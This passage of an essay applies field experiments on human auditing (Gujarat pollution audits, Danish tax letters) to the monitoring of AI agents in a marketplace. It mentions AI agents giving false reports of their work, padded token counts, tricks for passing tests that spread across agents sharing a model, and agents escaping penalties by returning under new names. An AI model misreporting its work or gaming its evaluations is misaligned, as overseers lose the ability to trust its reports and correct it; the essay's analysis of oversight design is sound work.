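The Gujarat experiment applies more to the companies that evaluate agents than to the agents themselves. If providers choose and pay the company that certifies their agents' abilities, it has a reason to give them good scores. An agent marketplace could instead assign evaluators at random, pay them from a common fund, and have someone else repeat a sample of the tests. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the people who re-checked the audits might have begun to collude with the auditors, so the marketplace would need to watch for similar collusion.

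The method used in China could help measure past misreporting. If a platform switched each provider from self-reported to metered token counts on a different date, a sudden fall in the counts on those dates would suggest earlier padding. The estimate would be reliable only if providers kept running the same models on similar jobs.

Someone also has to act on an accurate report. In Gujarat, the dirtiest factories faced a real risk of losing their electricity, but those just over the pollution limit mostly didn't and carried on as before. If a gateway blocks every order without a valid proof, each failure has a consequence, but a failure recorded in a signed log has none if nobody reads the log.

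### Copies, retraining and replacement

The Danish letters worked on people who could lose money or face prosecution. The company running a model faces those risks, but the model doesn't.

Penalties on people also depend on a lasting identity. A taxpayer can't discard a tax record, and a factory can't easily move to escape its regulator. A Gujarat auditor that lost its certificate would lose its income from every client. But an AI agent can return under a new name, so a penalty has to fall on its owner or on a locked deposit.

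Unlike a tax audit, which reveals little about the taxpayer's neighbours, a test of one AI agent reveals a good deal about every other agent with the same model, instructions and tools. But if a prompt injection or a trick for passing the test works on one of these agents, it will probably work on all of them.

Agents may also learn differently from people when they are caught. Duflo and colleagues found tentative evidence that auditors under the ordinary system reported more accurately after a recent re-check, perhaps because they realised it could happen again. An agent can learn this only if it remembers the audit or its developer retrains it on the results. If it is retrained, its earlier record may not predict its new behaviour well.

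The size of the human effects is also unlikely to carry over to AI agents. False reports of compliance fell by about 80% in Gujarat, where auditors had been misreporting their readings to keep their clients. Many of the false reports from AI agents appear to be mistakes instead. But developers have less need to rely on human data. Unlike a tax authority, which can test only one audit rate on a person in a given year, a developer can run the same model on the same task thousands of times at each rate.
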